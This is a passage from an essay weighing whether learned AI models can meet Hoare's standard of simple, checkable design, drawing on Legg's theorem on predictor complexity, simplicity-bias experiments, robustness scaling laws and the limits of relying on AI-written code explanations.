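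Data can also crash software whose code people have checked. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an updated configuration file. A flaw in the file caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines, and more than $5 billion in damage. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated the code in February and had released only data since. A learned model is an extreme case, because almost everything that determines its behaviour is in the data file.

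Training a model differs from compiling a program because a compiler has a specification. The compiled program must behave as the source code prescribes, and CompCert's developers proved that most of their compiler met this requirement. A defender of learned models can point out that programmers also read the source and rely on a compiler instead of reading the machine code that runs. Perhaps the training data are the source, and the training program is the compiler. But training has no comparable rule for what a model should do in a case that isn't among its million examples. It usually delivers at most a low error on those examples, which anyone can measure without reading the training program.

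Some training programs guarantee more. CORELS proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules scores better, and a program that fits an additive model guarantees the form of the result. Reading the code and data can also answer some questions about any model. If a loan model never receives the applicant's age, it can use age only through other facts that reveal it. But nobody can use these guarantees to predict how a large network will treat a new case. When it treats one badly, its developers face the problem Boiten describes, that retraining has unpredictable effects on everything else.

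### Essential complexity and Legg's theorem

In 1986 Fred Brooks distinguished accidental complexity in software, which comes from engineers' own tools and choices and which they can remove, from essential complexity, which comes from the problem. If users want a program to do thirty different things, no amount of skill will make it as simple as a program that does one. Hoare's complaint about ALGOL 68 was largely about accidental complexity. If recognising speech or translating a novel is essentially complicated, nobody could have written a simple program for it, and developers aren't being careless when they train a large network to do it.

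Richard Sutton goes further in *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay on why general methods that use more computing power keep overtaking human designs. He concludes that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about those contents and build only the methods that can find and capture the complexity. On this view, the training program should be simple, but the model it produces can't be. Sutton's evidence is that AI researchers have failed to find simple accounts of vision or language, which doesn't prove that none exist.

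*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each symbol before it appears. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

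The proof builds a sequence that defies the predictor:

1. Take any predictor p. At each step, ask for its guess and write down the opposite. In symbols, xₖ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₖ).
2. The predictor is wrong at every step, so it never learns this sequence, which we can call ω.
3. A program that generates ω needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. So K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is the length of those instructions and doesn't depend on p.
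4. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then ω is not one of them, so K(ω) > n.
5. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat. If we always write the opposite of its guess, we get 101010…, a simple pattern that this predictor gets wrong at every step. A programmer could add a rule for alternating symbols, but we could use the same method to produce a sequence that the improved predictor always gets wrong. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because we can work out which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one.

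Legg also shows that for large n, nobody can prove that a particular predictor has this power. Suppose such proofs existed in some formal system. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one, and print the predictor it was about. The program would need little more than the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. But the predictor would have a complexity of about n, so no program that short could print it. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000. A predictor with this power for large n could therefore never meet Hoare's standard, even though such predictors exist.

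These results concern predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, which is far more than practical systems need. Legg points out that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with 0s forever. A model of payments or street scenes only needs to learn the patterns that occur in them, and the theorem doesn't establish how complex those patterns are.

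The sequences that force a predictor to be long are also extremely hard to compute. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose generating program eventually needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one that fits. This is hopeless in practice, because after only 100 symbols it could need to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg notes that the main theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, so a predictor that can learn a very wide range of sequences can't be both short and fast. Large networks may be big partly because storing knowledge saves them from recomputing it.

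Legg's theorem is about length, though, and a long program need not be hard to check. A dictionary with 100,000 entries has no very short description, because the link between a word's spelling and its meaning is mostly arbitrary. Yet an editor can check each entry separately, because a mistake under "badger" doesn't affect "kettle". If every entry could affect every other, the editor would have about 5 billion pairs to consider. Similarly, the seL4 proof runs to about 200,000 lines, but a program can check it one step at a time. The theorem would allow a powerful predictor to be long and still be checkable in small, separate parts.

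Whether anyone can build a readable model depends on how well its knowledge separates into independent parts. Facts such as the capitals of countries separate easily. But a dictionary of answers to every possible sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10⁸⁰ entries, so a useful model has to combine what it knows, and its parts then affect one another. Training also doesn't reward keeping those parts separate. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that mathematics has proved that capable AI must be unreadable. Sutton's doubt that people will find the readable version is harder to answer, since nobody has found it so far.

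### Simple functions that learn the wrong thing

Even when a simple solution exists, training may find the wrong solution. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling swans from bears. A network that uses only colour will be right most of the time but wrong about polar bears, whereas one that recognises shapes could classify nearly all the animals correctly. The colour-based network is simpler, and training tends to produce it.

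To test how strong this preference is, the researchers made 50,000 pictures, each with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 was above a car and every 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the vehicles between pictures, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they shuffled the digits, the networks did no better than guessing. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although one network was right 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicles alone.

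Networks used only the simple cue even in another artificial dataset, where it could give at most 95% accuracy and each of the complicated cues could give 100%. They scored about 95%. Combining several networks didn't fix this, and neither did adversarial training, in which developers alter training examples to fool the network so that it learns to resist such changes.

All these data were artificial or made by joining real pictures, so that the cues could be specified exactly. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, make this point about the earlier evidence and establish the bias more rigorously, but for networks much smaller than those in use. Results for larger models are mixed. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with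 text, towards simpler or more complex functions. The simpler versions did better on unfamiliar kinds of picture and against attacks designed for a different model, but the more complex ones were better at resisting attacks aimed directly at them.

These experiments use "simple" in a different sense from Hoare's. Shah and his co-authors call a cue simple if a boundary with few straight pieces is enough to separate the answers. The network that computes this simple function still has millions of weights, and nobody could see from them that it ignored the vehicles, so the researchers had to find out by shuffling pictures. If the same function had been written as a rule, "answer car if the digit is 0", anyone who wanted to recognise vehicles would have rejected it at once. Hoare claimed that people can see whether a simple design is right, not that it always is. A simple function inside an opaque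 network can still be too crude, but people can't see that by inspecting it. The result is therefore a good reason not to reward simplicity in training for its own sake, but a weak objection to rule lists and additive models.

### Why resisting attacks may take a larger model

A more direct conflict arises if a model has to be larger to withstand attacks. Nakkiran (2019) gives a simple example in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. The right answer is +1 or −1, and each of many measurements, also +1 or −1, matches it 51% of the time. The sum of 100,000 measurements averages about 2,000 in the right direction, and chance typically moves it by only about 316, so its sign is almost always right.

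Now suppose each measurement can change by up to a half. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 91. An attacker can push them all the same way and move it by 50,000, which easily reverses the answer. Nakkiran proves that every weighted sum will be wrong under attack in at least a fixed share of cases, however many measurements there are. But rounding each measurement back to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely. In this example the robust program is only one step longer and just as easy to read.

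A second example has no such easy fix. The input is a string of random bits and a number that weakly encodes the answer. A simple program can read the number and always be right. An attacker can erase that number with a small change, and the program then has to compute the answer from the random bits. Nakkiran chooses a function for which this takes exponentially long. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but the example shows that there is no general limit to how much more complicated the robust program may have to be.

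Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that applies to a wide range of models, including neural networks. Suppose a model with p adjustable numbers learns from n examples, each described by d numbers. Let L be the largest amount by which its output can change for each unit of change in its input, so a small L makes the model hard to upset. If the labels contain some noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

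L ≥ √(nd/p).

A model with as many parameters as training examples can usually fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant L, the maximum rate at which its output changes with its input, is then at least √d, where d is the input dimension. With 60,000 examples and d = 100, a model with 60,000 parameters has an L of at least 10. Lowering this bound to 1 takes 6 million parameters, a hundred times as many.

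The proof relies on the fact that, with many input variables, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it will rarely fit random labels by luck. The chance that one such function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the formula.

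Bubeck and Sellke tried the formula on real data, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per picture, but the pictures vary in far fewer ways, perhaps 15 to 150. The formula then calls for 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks became robust on these digits at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, with 14 million photographs, the formula calls for 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the networks trained to be robust on it had at most about a billion.

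The result doesn't apply to a model that stops learning before it fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke name stopping early as a possible way out. It also gives a size that a model needs, not one that is enough. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extends the formula to more varied data and to models with several outputs, and also reviews what others have found since 2021:

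- Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the assumption about how the inputs spread out and got a weaker limit of √(n/p), without the factor d.
- Kumar, Luo and Sellke extended the result to sparse networks. They count the remaining weights and also the information contained in the choice of which weights to remove, so setting weights to zero doesn't automatically escape the limit.
- Bombari and colleagues found one kind of model that stays fragile at every size and another that becomes robust once p reaches about nd.

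Experiments on language models support the view that size alone doesn't make a model robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares 1-, 3- and 8-billion-weight versions of a model that scores other models' answers. The 3-billion-weight version was generally the most robust.

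Making a network smaller can make it easier to attack. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons, or a few directions in each weight matrix, have most of the effect on the output. Small changes along these had large effects, which attackers could exploit even after adversarial training. OpenAI's sparse models have a different structure, with zeros scattered over individual weights. But Barsbey and colleagues also cite work in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and extreme sparsity damaged it. Only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest of OpenAI's models, so somebody should test how easy these models are to attack before anyone recommends them as safer.

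None of this means that a robust model has to be unreadable. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd numbers are enough by constructing a model that reaches the limit. It stores each training input xᵢ with its label yᵢ and computes

f(x) = g(‖x − x₁‖)·y₁ + g(‖x − x₂‖)·y₂ + … + g(‖x − xₙ‖)·yₙ,

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the new input and a stored one, and g falls smoothly from 1 at a distance of 0 to 0 at a distance of 1. This is a dictionary of the training data. It is as large as the formula requires, it changes slowly, and anyone can check it an entry at a time. Unfortunately, it outputs 0 for any input that isn't close to a stored one, so it would be useless on most new pictures. Size and readability are compatible, then, and the difficulty is in getting useful predictions as well.

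### Who has to understand the system

At Elliott, Hoare let nobody build anything that he himself did not understand. Few modern products would pass that test. No single person can explain everything a laptop does to load a web page, from the browser down to the transistors, although the companies that make it together understand all its parts. The seL4 kernel wouldn't pass either, since no member of the team could keep its whole proof in mind.

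Shared understanding can serve the same purpose if people state exactly what each part needs from the others, as they do with Hoare triples. Without such statements, there may be gaps between people who each understand their own part perfectly, as there were in the Mark II. Shaw describes a team's attempt, reported in 1995, to build a system from reusable components. Several of the components were written as if each controlled the program's main loop. At a conference in 2026, an engineer in the semiconductor industry described changing data that his software collected for internal use. Users complained because they had come to depend on the data, which they were never supposed to see.

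Shared understanding also disappears when people leave. Shaw reports that much of the reasoning behind a design is passed on only by word of mouth, and that Ford has been trying to rehire senior engineers after losing critical knowledge when it replaced people with AI.

A trained network is badly suited to this division of labour, which depends on designers having built the system in modules. A thousand researchers who each studied a small group of neurons would be in the same position as Hoare's fifteen programmers, because nobody has specified what properties one group's output must have for the next, and training never enforced any such specification.

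Another possibility is to let an AI system do the reading. Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, argues that code only has to be "explainable to a human". He presents a Haskell program that he deliberately made hard to follow, and suggests asking a language model to explain it in Python, as if to a child. The explanation he prints is much clearer than the code. It describes a program that sorts the letters of a word alphabetically by sliding smaller letters forward until nothing moves.

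But the explanation also contains a mistake. One function is supposed to "report whether anything moved", and the Python code stores the result as "moved", but the value is True when nothing moved. The program still sorts correctly because the last function uses the same value under the name "done". Someone who relied on the comment or the name "moved" would take the value to mean the opposite of what it does. A reader could find this minor slip in a short example by running the code. An explanation of a large network would have the same weakness as the separate explanations that Rudin criticised, and a mistake in it would be much harder to find.

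When an AI system reads a design and reports no faults, people haven't seen for themselves that the design is sound. As with any review that finds nothing, the report's value depends on how likely the reviewer was to catch a fault. Testers can estimate that likelihood by planting faults, but the estimate will be too high if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones.

Human readers miss errors too. The seL4 programmers missed 144 defects in code they had deliberately kept plain, and people who could see the workings of an apartment-price model still missed its mistakes. If an AI reader catches more, it would be foolish to ignore it. But relying on one doesn't meet Hoare's standard of personal understanding, which, besides helping people find errors, meant that somebody who knew what the customers wanted could refuse a proposal. A person can still do this without reading everything,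 by reading the statement of what a system guarantees and leaving the proof to a checker. However, many learned tasks have no such statement that is short enough to read.

### Accepting limited objectives

Hoare's answer to the objection that some tasks are too complicated for a simple design was to attempt less. Legg similarly suggests restricting the range of problems, based on the mathematical result that a general predictor has to be complex. He finds this surprisingly difficult, because the two restrictions he tries, on the time or memory available to generate a sequence, make the problem trivial for a predictor with unlimited resources. He expects useful theories will have to limit the predictors too.

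For a hospital, attempting less might mean using a readable model of pneumonia risk instead of a system that advises doctors about everything. Its designers can state the task, and a doctor can inspect its 56 terms, but it covers only pneumonia. Covering thirty conditions would take thirty models, each with its own data and reviewers, and someone would have to decide which one to use for a patient with three of the conditions. Brooks's essential complexity would then return in the connections between the simple models.

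The hospital would also lose answers to questions that nobody foresaw. These answers are a large part of what people value in general models, and no list of approved tasks can provide them. Some patients would be harmed because their doctors missed a rare disease that they could have caught with a broader system. A cautious design can do harm by omission, and an audit of that design alone will not reveal the harm.

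Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. Shaw arranges applications by how much harm a failure would do and by how likely a person is to notice a problem in time to step in. Many hidden faults are tolerable in an assistant that drafts letters for someone to read and correct, and limiting it to a few kinds of letter would gain very little. At the other extreme, users of a program that controls a chemical reactor without supervision have good reason to accept fewer features, slower operation or lower output in return for a design that people can check.

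A limit also has to last, and Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities. Suppose an office finds that its drafting assistant is nearly always right, so it lets the assistant send letters without anyone reading them, and later approve refunds. The model hasn't changed, but failures now do more harm and fewer people are watching, so its use requires much stronger evidence than before. Somebody has to have the authority to refuse new uses. Hoare had that authority at Elliott after the Mark II failed, but not in the ALGOL group, where the language kept growing despite his several attempts to limit it.
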